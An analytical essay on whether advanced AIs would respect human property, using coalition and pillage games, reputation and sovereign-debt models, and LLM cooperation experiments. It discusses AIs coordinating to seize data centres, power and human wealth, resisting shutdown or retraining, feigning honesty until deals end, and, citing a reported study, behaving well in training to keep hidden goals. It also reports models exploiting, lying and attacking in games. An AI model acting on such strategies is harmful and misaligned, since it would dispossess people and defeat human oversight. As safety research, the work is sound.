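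The AIs could also seize the data centres together. If they divided them in proportion to their power, they would have 3.75, 5 and 6.25, and the balance between them would not change. Fear of being the next target would give each AI a reason to insist on its share, but not to leave the humans alone. The AIs would have to agree on the value of the data centres and the strength of each AI, and an AI that distrusted the others' estimates might prefer to leave things as they were.

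Whom the strong spare can depend on how they divide the gains. In another model in Jandoc's dissertation, the winners share a prize in every round and add their shares to their power. With powers of 1, 1.5, 8 and 10 and a prize of 3, Jandoc finds that no two or three members can safely remove the rest if they share the prize in proportion to power. If they shared it equally, the three strongest could safely remove the weakest, because they would then have powers of 2.5, 9 and 11, and the strongest would no longer outweigh the other two combined.

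AIs would also have strength that doesn't come from wealth, such as skill at hacking. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2023), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, study three players whose power is their wealth plus some strength of their own. They find that a stable set often doesn't exist, and that splits leaving something for everyone are stable only in special cases. If any two players can always beat the third, even when the third has all the wealth, the only splits that can be stable give two players half each and the third nothing. If the players are two AIs and a human population, the humans could be left with nothing, even though this case optimistically assumes that their help would decide any fight between the AIs.

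*Stable sets in majority pillage games* examines a version in which the larger group prevails and wealth only breaks ties. Billions of humans would do well if power worked like that, but an AI that can copy itself could outnumber them.

Grace's precedent reason and the fear in these models could protect humans at different times. By the calculation in the previous section, an AI has most to fear from a bad precedent when human property is small compared with its own. In the pillage and coalition models, human property matters to the AIs only while it is large enough to change the balance of power between them. As the AI economy outgrew the human one, human property would become too small to do this, and humans would have to rely more on precedent.

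Humans might try to sell their data centres while AIs still needed to keep them from one another, but a seller has to be able to make the buyer pay. In *Power and efficiency in production pillage games*, transferring land to better farmers would raise total output, but the old owners would lose the power they need to compel compensation, so they block the transfer. Humans who sold data centres to Five would have the same difficulty collecting their money. Three and Four would also have as much reason to prevent the sale as to prevent a theft, because either would strengthen Five by the same amount. Their fear of Five would give them no reason to care whether the humans had agreed to the transfer.

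## Would an AI that took from humans lose its trading partners?

An AI with no fear of being robbed might still leave human property alone if taking it would make others refuse to deal with it. Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument of this kind in *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, he imagines a Foole who thinks it reasonable to break a promise whenever that pays, especially if the gain is so great that he need no longer fear anyone. Hobbes replies that where there is no government, nobody is strong or clever enough to survive without allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to cheat those who help him can expect no protection beyond his own strength. Others may let him into their group by mistake, but he would be foolish to rely on that for his survival. Hobbes also argues from precedent that a rebel who seizes a throne teaches others to do the same.

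The Foole in Hobbes's *Leviathan* has his strongest case when breaking an agreement would gain him so much that he no longer needs allies. Hobbes answers only that nobody can reasonably expect to succeed at this, which may not be true of an AI about to become stronger than everyone else combined. Hobbes also has in mind a man who cheats his own allies. If an AI robbed people it had never depended on, the AIs it did depend on might not conclude that it would rob them too.

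How much an AI would lose by taking from humans depends on who would stop trading with it. Humans would have the most reason for alarm, but the AI may not need anything they sell. Other AIs would probably have more to offer and less reason to worry.

### What an AI would lose by attacking humans

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) work out how much trade with humans would have to be worth. They start from a world without such trade, where an AI's goals differ somewhat from its owner's. The owner would prefer to retrain or delete the AI, which the law allows, and the AI would prefer to prevent this. They treat humans as one player and AIs as another, count shutting an AI down as an attack, and measure payoffs in arbitrary units.

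| | Humans leave AIs alone | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AIs leave humans alone | 3,000 each | AIs 0, humans 5,000 |
| AIs attack | AIs 5,000, humans 0 | 1,000 each |

Whatever humans do, the AIs do better by attacking. They get 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans are peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if humans attack. The same is true for humans, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace. A treaty would not help, because whoever broke it successfully would leave no court to punish the breach.

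Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AIs make small, ordinary contracts, such as designing a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court, the buyer does best to take the goods and not pay, so nobody trades. If the wronged party can sue, cheating yields less than performing the contract, and each side gains 3 from every deal. An attack still yields 5,000, but it can happen only once, while the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than it would have from an attack.

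This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just raise the number of deals needed, but if the discount rate is high enough, no number of deals is enough. At 5 percent a year, 5,000 now is worth as much as 250 a year forever, so with a gain of 3 per deal, the two sides would have to make at least 84 deals a year. At one deal a year, all future trade would be worth only about 60.

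Even when trade is worth more than an attack, peace depends on what each side expects of the other. Suppose the AIs get 6,000 from trade if both sides stay peaceful, and nothing if they stay peaceful and humans attack. If the AIs attack, they get 5,000 if humans are peaceful and 1,000 if humans attack too. Attacking is then better for the AIs if they think the probability of a human attack is above 50 percent. If trade were worth 20,000, that threshold would rise to about 94 percent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to give AIs rights early, while humans could still make them work for nothing. Giving up that free labour would be costly, so it would be good evidence that humans meant to cooperate.

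Reputation plays no part in this model, because there is no one else to see what the AIs do. They lose the trade because they have destroyed the people they traded with. But the same calculation applies to an AI that robs a few people and finds that the rest will no longer work for it. Other humans would quickly see the robbery as a threat to themselves, so the AI would probably lose most of its trade with them. Whether that loss would matter to the AI depends on how much the trade was worth.

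### What humans would have to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their solution fails if humans have nothing to offer. AIs could buy land or chips from humans for a while, but once humans had sold those, they would have only their work left to sell. Salib and Goldstein think that work could stay valuable even if AIs were better at everything. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges 300 dollars. Alice hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her 500 dollars in lost fees.

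An AI can copy itself, so it doesn't run short of time as Alice does, but it may run short of chips. If so, it would do better to pay people to look after its servers and use all its chips for more valuable work, since people don't need AI chips to live. People do need energy, so an AI short of energy would prefer to do the work itself. In Salib and Goldstein's account, it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and leave humans to starve.

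In the AXRP episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Daniel Filan also pointed out that Alice's argument shows only that Betty will earn something, which might be less than she needs to stay alive. He added that explaining a job to a human might take a much smarter AI more effort than doing it. Salib agreed that both could happen.

He also agreed that peace could break down well before human work lost its value. If both sides could see that trade would end on a known date soon, they would expect a fight then, and each would want to strike first. The argument works only if it isn't obvious that trade will run out. Filan joked that researchers should study the question but not tell the AIs the answer.

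Salib gives Guatemala as an example of a weaker party that trade protects. The United States could seize its natural resources without much military difficulty, but a seizure would cost something, and Guatemalans are happy to sell their coffee. Trade protects Guatemalans because they grow the coffee, but it would not protect rentiers, whose land and data centres an AI could use without them.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes violence less likely. In one survey of the research, about twice as many studies linked trade between countries to peace as linked it to conflict. But countries on good terms also trade more, so this is weak evidence that trade causes peace. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In these cases, though, both economies kept producing, so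 they are a poor guide to how AIs would treat people who produced nothing.

### How many partners would have to leave?

If humans have little to sell, the reputation reason has to come from other AIs. Suppose an AI can gain G, once, by taking human property. Its trade with other AIs is worth S a year to it, and it discounts the future at a rate r. If a share q of that trade disappears for good after the theft, the AI loses q · S every year, which has a present value of q · S / r. Honesty pays when

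G < q · S / r, or q > r · G / S.

With G = 10, S = 2 and r = 5 percent, more than a quarter of the trade must disappear. The table gives this share for other values of S and r, with G still at 10.

| Trade worth each year | r = 1% | r = 5% | r = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 100% | no share is enough |
| 2 | 5% | 25% | 100% |
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 20% |

S is only what the AI gains from trade compared with its next best option. If it buys parts for 100 a year and could make them itself for 102, it loses only 2 a year by losing the supplier. AIs that can make almost anything they need will have a small S however much they trade, so reputation would be a weak restraint on them even if every partner left.

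Partners might also come back. In the example, if all of them left, they would have to stay away for about six years before the AI lost more than it gained from the theft. A five-year boycott would cost it about 8.7, less than the 10 it had gained. But each partner loses money while it stays away, and one that returns early may get good terms from an AI short of suppliers.

Trading partners can stop dealing with an AI that took from humans only if they know which AI did it. An AI with a one in two chance of escaping blame faces half the expected loss, so in the example, more than half of its trade would have to disappear if it were caught to deter it. AIs may find it easy to act through copies or companies that nobody can trace to them. But computers keep detailed records, and taking the property of a large part of humanity would be hard to hide.

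Partners also need a selfish reason to leave. Suppose a partner keeps assets worth 50 with the taker and gains 1 a year by doing so. It should leave if it puts the yearly risk of losing the assets above 2 percent. A partner that pays on delivery and leaves nothing with the taker has no such reason to leave, even if the theft shocks it. So q depends mostly on how much of the AI's trade requires others to trust it.

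Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of how confiscation drove away Portugal's trading partners around 1600. The Inquisition seized the property of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. If a merchant owed money abroad when he was imprisoned, his foreign creditors could not recover it, so they became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants at all. The Inquisition was not targeting these creditors, but its confiscations cost them money, which gave them a reason to withdraw that did not depend on sympathy for the victims. AIs that lent to humans, or held shares alongside them, would similarly lose from a theft aimed only at humans.

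### Reputation among strangers

Filan asked Salib why AIs would need contracts at all if reputation could serve the same purpose. Most purchases are too small to be worth a lawsuit, and buyers trust the seller because a cheated customer can complain in public. Salib agreed that reputation matters a great deal, but he thinks it builds on law and works best in small groups whose members deal with one another repeatedly. He cited Robert Ellickson's *Order Without Law*, on neighbours who settle disputes by informal norms. Someone buying a 6,000-dollar battery from an unknown seller on Amazon relies on ratings but also on being able to sue.

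Salib and Goldstein expect an economy of advanced AIs to be complex and full of dealings between strangers, so they don't think reputation could replace law. This is uncertain. If a few developers' systems did most of the trading, reputation might be enough, because they would deal with one another constantly and could check every past transaction. But an economy could also consist of millions of short-lived agents under changing names, and then traders could not link an agent to its past conduct.

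The need for law weakens reputation as a reason to respect human property. The trading partners of an AI that took from humans would want courts that protected them, but those courts need not protect humans. An AI could rob humans and still be a safe partner for other AIs if both sides knew that a court would enforce its contracts with them. The more reliably courts enforced those contracts, the less its treatment of anyone else would matter to its partners.

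### Why a cheat might behave well for a long time

Reputation has another weakness when everyone knows when their dealings will end. The economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with a monopoly in each of several towns. In each town in turn, a potential rival decides whether to enter. Suppose the store earns 2 in a town if the rival stays out. If the rival enters and the store shares the market, the rival gains 0.5 and the store gets nothing. If the store starts a price war, the rival loses 0.5 and the store loses 1.

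Every rival enters and the store never fights, even though fighting the first rival seems an obvious way to frighten off the others. In the last town the store has nobody left to frighten, so it won't fight there, and the last rival enters. Fighting in the second-to-last town would then achieve nothing, so the store shares that market too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first.

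Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found that a little doubt can reverse this result. Suppose the rivals think there is a small chance that the store enjoys price wars. An ordinary store now has a reason to fight, because giving in once would prove that it was ordinary. The last rival stays out only if it thinks the chance that the store enjoys price wars is more than one half. The rival before it needs only a quarter, since it knows that an ordinary store may fight to hide that it is ordinary. The required chance halves with each extra town. If more than ten towns remain, a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough to keep rivals out.

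Similar reasoning could make a selfish AI act honestly. The rivals become partners deciding whether to trust the AI with their property, and the store that likes fighting becomes an AI that would never steal. If each partner would gain as much from honest dealing as it would lose from a theft, the halving works the same way. An AI that would steal if it were safe should then behave well while more than ten deals remain, as long as others think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is honest. So if developers sometimes succeed in training AIs to respect property, this might also improve the behaviour of AIs in which the training failed.

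This good behaviour would not last through the final few deals, when a selfish AI has less and less to gain from pretending. It also depends on everyone seeing what the AI has done before, and on the AI being patient. With the payoffs above, an ordinary store gives in to the first rival if it values a gain one round away at less than a third of the same gain today. An AI that expected its developer to replace it soon might be that impatient, and one that expected to overpower everybody soon would have few deals left to protect.

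A reputation for toughness, like the one the store builds in Kreps and Wilson's model, could work against humans. The Athenians at Melos feared that their subjects would see mercy as weakness. Similarly, an AI that wanted the property of many weak owners might crush the first few who resisted so that the others would give in. It could lose the trust of AIs that were free to go elsewhere, but humans who could not leave would fear it more. If it had much more to gain from frightened humans than from trusting AIs, concern for its reputation would be a reason to be ruthless.

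### Why a defaulter may not need credit

Governments borrow abroad although foreign creditors usually can't go to court to seize what they own at home. One explanation is that a country repays to protect its reputation. Bulow and Rogoff (1989) argued in *Sovereign Debt* that, under fairly general conditions, reputation alone cannot support lending to small countries, and that creditors must have some direct way to punish a country that doesn't pay.

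The main reason is that a defaulter can save. Suppose a country borrows in bad years and repays in good ones, at 5 percent interest, and lenders never let it owe more than 100. It now owes 100. If it is honest, it pays 15 next year, a good one, and owes 90 after interest. The following year is bad. Interest raises the debt to 94.5, and the country borrows 5.5 to get through the year, so it owes 100 again.

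If it defaults instead, it can deposit 10 of the 15 in a foreign bank and spend the other 5. By the bad year the deposit has grown to 10.5. The country withdraws it all, uses 5.5 in place of the loan it can no longer get, and spends the other 5. It is 5 better off in each year and can do the same again. Since its debt must have some highest level, at some point it will gain by defaulting. Lenders can foresee this, so they won't lend on its reputation alone.

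An AI that had taken human property would be in a similar position, except that it would start with large savings. It could pay suppliers in advance and cover its own losses, so losing access to credit would do it little harm. Partners who insisted on payment first would have no reason to refuse to trade with it.

The defaulter's plan depends on a foreign bank keeping its promises to a country known for breaking its own. In Hobbes's terms, somebody still has to receive the cheat into society. If other AIs felt free to keep the deposits of an AI that took from humans, or to accept its advance payments and deliver nothing, that AI would have nowhere safe to save. The other AIs would profit from punishing it this way. Courts that protected every depositor, including thieves, would remove this threat.

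Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck reached a more hopeful result in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988). Lenders in their model distinguish excusable defaults, which follow bad luck, from repudiation, which is inexcusable. They keep lending after an excusable default, but a country that repudiates its debts loses its reputation, which hurts it more than not paying helps it. Countries in the model therefore sometimes default but never repudiate. Lenders may limit loans to a country that cares little about the future. Among AIs, a reputation reason to spare human property would likewise depend on which kinds of taking the other AIs excused. If they didn't count robbing humans as theft, q could be close to zero even if all of them saw it happen.

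## Do today's AI systems respond to reputation and precedent?

The AIs in these arguments are much stronger than any that exist, but researchers can already watch language models play the games economists use to study trust. Many of these games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, which Salib and Goldstein applied to AIs and humans. Each player either cooperates, which is the peaceful move, or defects, which is the hostile one. Two selfish strangers who play only once should both defect.

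Players who will meet again have a reason to cooperate. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in repeated games with one another and with programs that imitated human strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, if GPT-4's partner defected once, GPT-4 defected in every later round. But GPT-4 was responding to a partner that had cheated it directly. For reputation to matter, players who only heard about the cheating would have to react as well.

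### Cooperation among strangers

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and changed the rules to see what made cooperation more common. In the reputation version, each player met a new partner every round and saw what that partner had done in the last three rounds. Each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another, so play lasted five rounds on average. In the table, 0 percent means the models did no better than if everyone had defected, and 100 percent means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated.

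| Rules | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| One round, no record | 7% |
| New partners, whose recent moves are visible | 32% |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' moves visible too | 23% |
| Same partner every round | 59% |
| Players may let a mediator move for them | 70% |
| Players may sign binding contracts | 80% |

The two reputation results have margins of error of 14 and 10 points, so the gap between them may be due to chance. Both results are well below the one for playing the same partner repeatedly.

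In theory, reputation could have sustained full cooperation. Suppose that others cooperate with a player in the prisoner's dilemma only as long as he has never defected. Over five rounds, a player who always cooperates gets 2 points a round, or 10 in total, while one who always defects gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, or 7 in total. But this requires players to reward a clean record, and the models rarely did. They cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They punished more reliably, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had just defected.

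Tewolde and colleagues also found that models in the prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when further rounds were less likely. A player who cared about their reputation would do the opposite. In games with reputation, 58 percent of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about what the other players would do.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, tested more directly whether models behave better when others are watching. They used two small chat models and three small reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In each game, a model played one round with a stranger whose public score it could see. They told the model in half the games that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous. Publicity raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points among the reasoning models and by 3.9 points among the chat models.

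The models responded to other players' reputations much more than they protected their own. The reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and the chat models 37 points more often. These models may have done better than those in *CoopEval* because a single score is easier to use than a list of past moves, which Tewolde and colleagues suspect their models handled badly. When their choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against strangers with the top score of 5 than against those with a 4. Jung and colleagues suggest that the models were exploiting the most trustworthy partners when doing so could not hurt their own reputation.

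Agents can also spread reputations by talking. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites an experiment in which gossip sustained cooperation among selfish language models, as long as each read the others' messages before acting. But gossip helps only if the agents judge bad conduct harshly enough. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) concludes that current models tend to judge too leniently and may fail to prevent exploitation in the long run.

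What the judges count as bad conduct also matters. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), which studies gossip among selfish models, distinguishes rules that judge an agent only by its actions from rules that also consider the reputation of the agent on the receiving end. Under the first kind, robbing a human would count against an AI as much as robbing another AI, but under the second, AIs with a low opinion of humans might excuse the robbery.

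### Markets where agents can cheat

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, set up a market of 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods but benefited only from the other two. An agent that was offered a trade could accept, refuse, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Ng and Shen told the agents that they owed one another no loyalty and should maximise their own gains. They compared eight sets of rules while increasing the number of disruptive agents in the market.

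Under one set of rules, everyone could see a score for each agent. After every trade, the new score was nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the latest result, which was 1 for an honest trade and 0 for a theft. One theft lowers a perfect score only to 0.9, and seven honest trades recover more than half of the loss. An agent that stole in one trade out of ten would average about 0.9, so buyers would need to treat even a small drop as a warning.

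The best rules let agents hand a trade to a neutral mediator, which could make sure that both sides delivered. Ng and Shen also cite RepuNet, an earlier reputation system in which cooperation rose from 19 to 85 percent when agents could cut their links to defectors. The reputation reason relies on the threat that partners will leave, and this result suggests that language models can carry out that threat.

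Ratings alone did not stop sellers from misrepresenting their goods in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-4o played both the buyers and the sellers. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, while buyers found out only after paying and could then leave a public thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Deception fell when sellers could back their claims with a deposit, which a buyer could win by showing that the claim was false. But the deposits depended on a platform that would enforce the rules against any seller.

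Reputation has even less effect on an agent that can easily change its identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses markets in which AI agents can do this, and argues that financial penalties can deter cheating where reputation alone does not.

### What a stronger agent takes

The experiments so far involve players of roughly equal power, but *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave one player more power than the others. Four copies of the same model shared a pool worth 120 for up to 12 rounds. Each could take up to 30 a round, and whatever they left doubled before the next round, up to a limit of 120. A player earned a third of what it took plus a quarter of what everyone left in the pool. In one version, a "boss" saw what the others took before choosing its own amount, still limited to 30. In another, a "king" chose last and could take everything that remained. In a third,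 the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

A selfish king should wait until the last round to take everything. If all four players take 15 a round, the pool never shrinks and each earns 5 + 15 = 20 a round, or 240 in total. If the king instead takes the remaining 75 in the first round, it earns 25 and the pool is gone. In the last round, taking everything earns the king 25 instead of 20.

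Borah ran each version five times with each model. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equal players | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

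GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96 percent of what the others had left, and their games ended after one round. In the two successful games that Borah describes in detail, GPT-4o's and o3's kings did roughly what the calculation recommends, taking little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one. Gemini 3.1 Flash was the only other model whose pool always survived a king.

Poor arithmetic mostly doesn't explain why the kings emptied the pool. When Borah asked six of the models to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable strategy that earned more, they chose the sustainable strategy 92 to 96 percent of the time. The LessWrong post *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing what an action will lead to from giving that knowledge weight when acting. An AI could likewise explain why robbing humans would set a dangerous precedent and rob them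 anyway.

Even the patient kings had only one reason to hold back, which was that the pool would grow again. That reason, like the motive of Thompson's paperclip maker, would not protect rentiers. The kings were not worried about precedent, because the other players could not punish them and no stronger player would arrive later.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put two agents side by side with little energy left and none to gather. Either could kill the other and take its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83 percent of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50 percent, while five other models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 percent of trials. When the instructions described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 percent. The percentages suggest only six trials per model, so the exact rates are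 imprecise, but the large effect of the wording is a reason not to treat any model's rate as a fixed trait.

The 2025 study *Survival Games* comes closer to the case of an AI and a human owner. Different language models controlled a robot that shared scarce food with its owner, played by GPT-4o. Some models repeatedly behaved unethically, while others consistently did not.

### Models that think about their successors

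The precedent reason requires an AI to consider how its present acts will change what happens to it later. GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, has done something slightly similar. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned about how developers might use its answers in training. For example, it considered that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely in future. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reviewing ordinary tests for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. Nobody had prompted the model to reason this way, and the tests did not mention training.

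Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the model developed the habit during training, as it tried to work out what its graders would reward. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. They warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and keep those goals for later.

This is only loosely related to the precedent reason. GLM-5.3 was considering how training would change its own later conduct, whereas an AI that fears precedent considers how its conduct will change what others do to it. The model had no property to lose, and its reasoning did not involve a stronger party that might copy its example. The finding is relevant mainly because it shows that a present model can consider effects beyond its immediate task without being told to.

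Assadi's argument about obsolescence depends partly on whether an AI regards its upgraded version as itself and cares what happens to it. The LessWrong post on the aftermath of actions reports that models sometimes take later versions into account when they act, and that some describe those versions as their future selves. A model that saw its successor this way might worry less about becoming obsolete, because it would expect the successor to inherit its position.

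### Good conduct without strategic reasons

A model may cooperate for non-strategic reasons. Developers train chat models to be agreeable, and this seems to have affected some of the results. In Jung and colleagues' repeated games, Llama-3.1-8B's cooperation rate was 28 points higher after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated. A player who used cooperation to influence others would not reward exploitation. Models are also trained on a great deal of human writing about the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason their models did best in that game.

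Telling a model to be selfish removes some of this agreeableness. In *CoopEval*, nearly all the newer models defected when they played once with no record, while the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. But the models were playing a role, so their choices are evidence of how well they reason on behalf of a selfish player and only weak evidence of what they would want without that instruction. Models' patience also depended on the wording. When Jung and colleagues reminded Qwen3-8B that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, it became better at telling generous partners from exploitative ones, and the gap between its cooperation with the two rose from 53 to 80 points.

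Models may also recognise an experiment as a test. OpenAI found that by the end of one stage of training, its models' reasoning about tests and rewards had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in a safety evaluation. A simple game about sharing money looks very much like a test, so either good or bad behaviour in one might reflect a guess about what the graders want. A model might behave badly, for example, if it decides that the point is to win.

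### How to test the precedent reason

No published experiment appears to test the precedent reason directly. Such a test could start with five AIs that own 100 units each and a weaker party that owns 50, produces nothing and cannot resist. The AIs vote by majority on whether to take the 50 and split it, which would give them 10 each. Then a newcomer arrives that is strong enough to take everything they own. Nobody trades, so the AIs have no trading partners to lose.

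The experimenters would first need to know whether robbing the weaker party makes newcomers more likely to rob the five AIs. They could show some newcomers that the AIs had robbed the weaker party, show others that they had spared it, and compare how often the newcomers robbed the AIs. Suppose that newcomers robbed 20 percent of the groups that had spared the weaker party and 40 percent of the groups that had robbed it. Each AI could then expect 0.8 × 100 = 80 from sparing it and 0.6 × 110 = 66 from robbing it. If newcomers instead robbed only 25 percent of the groups that had robbed the weaker party, each AI could expect 82.5 from robbing it, which is more than the 80 from sparing it. With the risk after sparing still at 20 percent, the two choices would be worth the same if the risk after robbing were about 27 percent.

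The experimenters could test whether the five AIs foresee this. In some games they would tell the AIs that the newcomer will know what they did, in others that it will not, and in others that no newcomer is coming. Kind AIs would spare the weaker party in all three cases, and greedy, short-sighted ones would rob it in all three. AIs that feared setting a precedent would spare it only when the newcomer would know. If they also calculated well, they would rob it even then if the amount at stake was large enough to outweigh the extra risk.

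A further version could make the weaker party human. If newcomers that had seen AIs rob humans were no more likely to rob the AIs than newcomers that had not, the precedent would not have endangered the AIs.

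## Could AIs take human property without endangering their own?

Critics of the precedent argument expect that AIs could take human property without making their own less secure, because they think AIs would respect property only among themselves.

David Hume discussed this idea in 1751. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, he imagined rational creatures who live among people but are so weak in body and mind that they can never resist or make anyone regret mistreating them. He thought humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not restrain people. The creatures could own nothing securely: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

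Hume reached this conclusion because he thought people follow rules of property only where the rules are useful. Nobody claims to own air, because there is plenty for everyone, and survivors of a shipwreck seize whatever might save them. Rules that start within a family spread to several families when they join into one society, and then to other societies that deal with it, but only as far as they are useful. *Hume on Resentment* concludes from this that only rough equals belong to a true society in Hume's sense, because their interests help determine the conventions that create duties of justice.

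Hume thought people plainly stood in this relation to animals, and that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine the same relation there. He also saw that a weaker group can escape if the stronger group doesn't stay united. In many nations, he wrote, men denied women all property and were strong enough to keep doing so when united, but women could usually win over enough men to "break the confederacy".

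In Hume's imagined case, the strong act as one, so they suffer no harm from taking what the weak own. The precedent argument assumes many strong parties who fear one another, so one that robs the weak may face trouble from the others. Whether Hume's conclusion applies to AIs therefore depends on whether robbing humans would make AIs less safe from each other.

### Hens and mice

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could take human property without endangering their own. They imagine two AIs that agree to leave each other's things alone unless both gain from a trade. That agreement gives neither AI a reason to decide that most of the Earth belongs to humans, who could not put up much of a fight. They also doubt that stealing from humans would give an AI a bad reputation, since people would not call a man a thief for taking eggs from a hen in his barn. They add that nobody respected the dodo's property,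 that the few laws protecting pets and ecosystems follow human tastes, and that until fairly recently people often ignored the property of humans from other cultures.

People can take a hen's eggs without endangering their own property because nobody has ever treated the eggs as hers. AIs, however, would probably have spent years treating human property as property, paying rent on it and lending against it. They would be more like a tenant who pays the same landlady every month for ten years, then stops paying and keeps the house. Other landlords would take notice, though less so if he had told them all along that he paid only because the police made him.

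Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose founders put real mice in charge. The mice make decisions by running over a board with options written on it, the law tells humans to obey, and the mice own most of the property. Yudkowsky and Soares predict, though not with certainty, that the humans would end up with almost all the power and that the laws giving mice most of the property would not last. They don't claim to know when this would happen or what government would follow.

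Human owners would be better placed than the mice, which can't read a lease, notice a theft or complain about one. They also wouldn't need to govern AIs, only to keep collecting income from them. But the story does support the narrower claim that a law sending wealth every year from capable agents to creatures who can't enforce it will last only if the capable agents have their own reasons to keep it.

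### Why a clean line matters

Grace saw the same danger and worked out how a clean line would help the takers.

A clean division of society into AIs and humans would make a robbery easier to organise. In the earlier example of ten equally powerful AIs, an organiser needed six votes, and any AI it approached might report it. With a clean division, each AI can guess that the others will side with other AIs, and that the others are guessing the same. They might all act without sending any messages. An AI considering reporting the plan would have to worry that the majority would punish it instead of the robbers.

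A clear line between humans and AIs would also weaken the precedent. If no other division is as obvious, robbing humans looks like a special case, and nobody should assume that robbing another group would be as easy to arrange.

This second effect requires the line between humans and AIs to be the only clear one, but AIs are also sharply divided among themselves. Each model comes from a known developer in a known country, and all its copies share the same weights, the numbers that training produces. Suppose four of the ten AIs run on one developer's model and three each on two others. Once the humans have nothing left, an obvious next way to divide the AIs is by developer, and any two of the three groups have the six votes they need to rob the third.

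An AI can't be sure how others would interpret a robbery. Some might conclude that it is fine to rob humans, and others that it is fine to rob anyone weak. The earlier calculation about precedent can be extended to show how much doubt would deter the AI. As before, W is its wealth, g is its gain from taking human property, and r is both its rate of return and its discount rate. Let p be the chance that the line fails to hold. If the line holds, the AI's property is worth W + g. If it fails, the AI faces a yearly risk h of losing everything, and its property is worth only r(W + g) / (r + h). The expected loss from taking is therefore

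p · (W + g) · h / (r + h).

The AI does better to leave humans alone if this is more than g, which means

p > s · (r + h) / h,

where s = g / (W + g) is the human share of their combined wealth. The table gives the chance of failure needed to deter the AI when r is 5 percent.

| Human share of wealth | Yearly risk of 2% if the line fails | Yearly risk of 20% if the line fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 2.5% |
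| 20% | 70% | 25% |
| 50% | no chance is enough | 62.5% |

When humans own little, an AI gains by taking their property only if the critics are almost certainly right that the line between human and AI property would hold. With a human share of 2 percent and a yearly risk of 2 percent, an AI that was 90 percent sure the line would hold should still leave humans alone. When humans own half of everything, the AI might take their property even if it expected the line to fail. Mowshowitz thinks that if humans don't lose their wealth quickly enough in other ways, AIs will probably coordinate to seize it while respecting one another's property. He says this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth and little power.

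### Blurring the line

Grace's remedy is to make it less obvious who would side with whom. A vast range of different AIs and human-machine combinations would help, and so would trade and friendship between humans and AIs. She thought it would be terrible to start with separate laws for humans and AIs, or with separate legal systems like those of foreign nations. Assadi similarly thinks humans would be in more danger if they suddenly met a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs than if many kinds of AI developed gradually inside organisations that also included humans.

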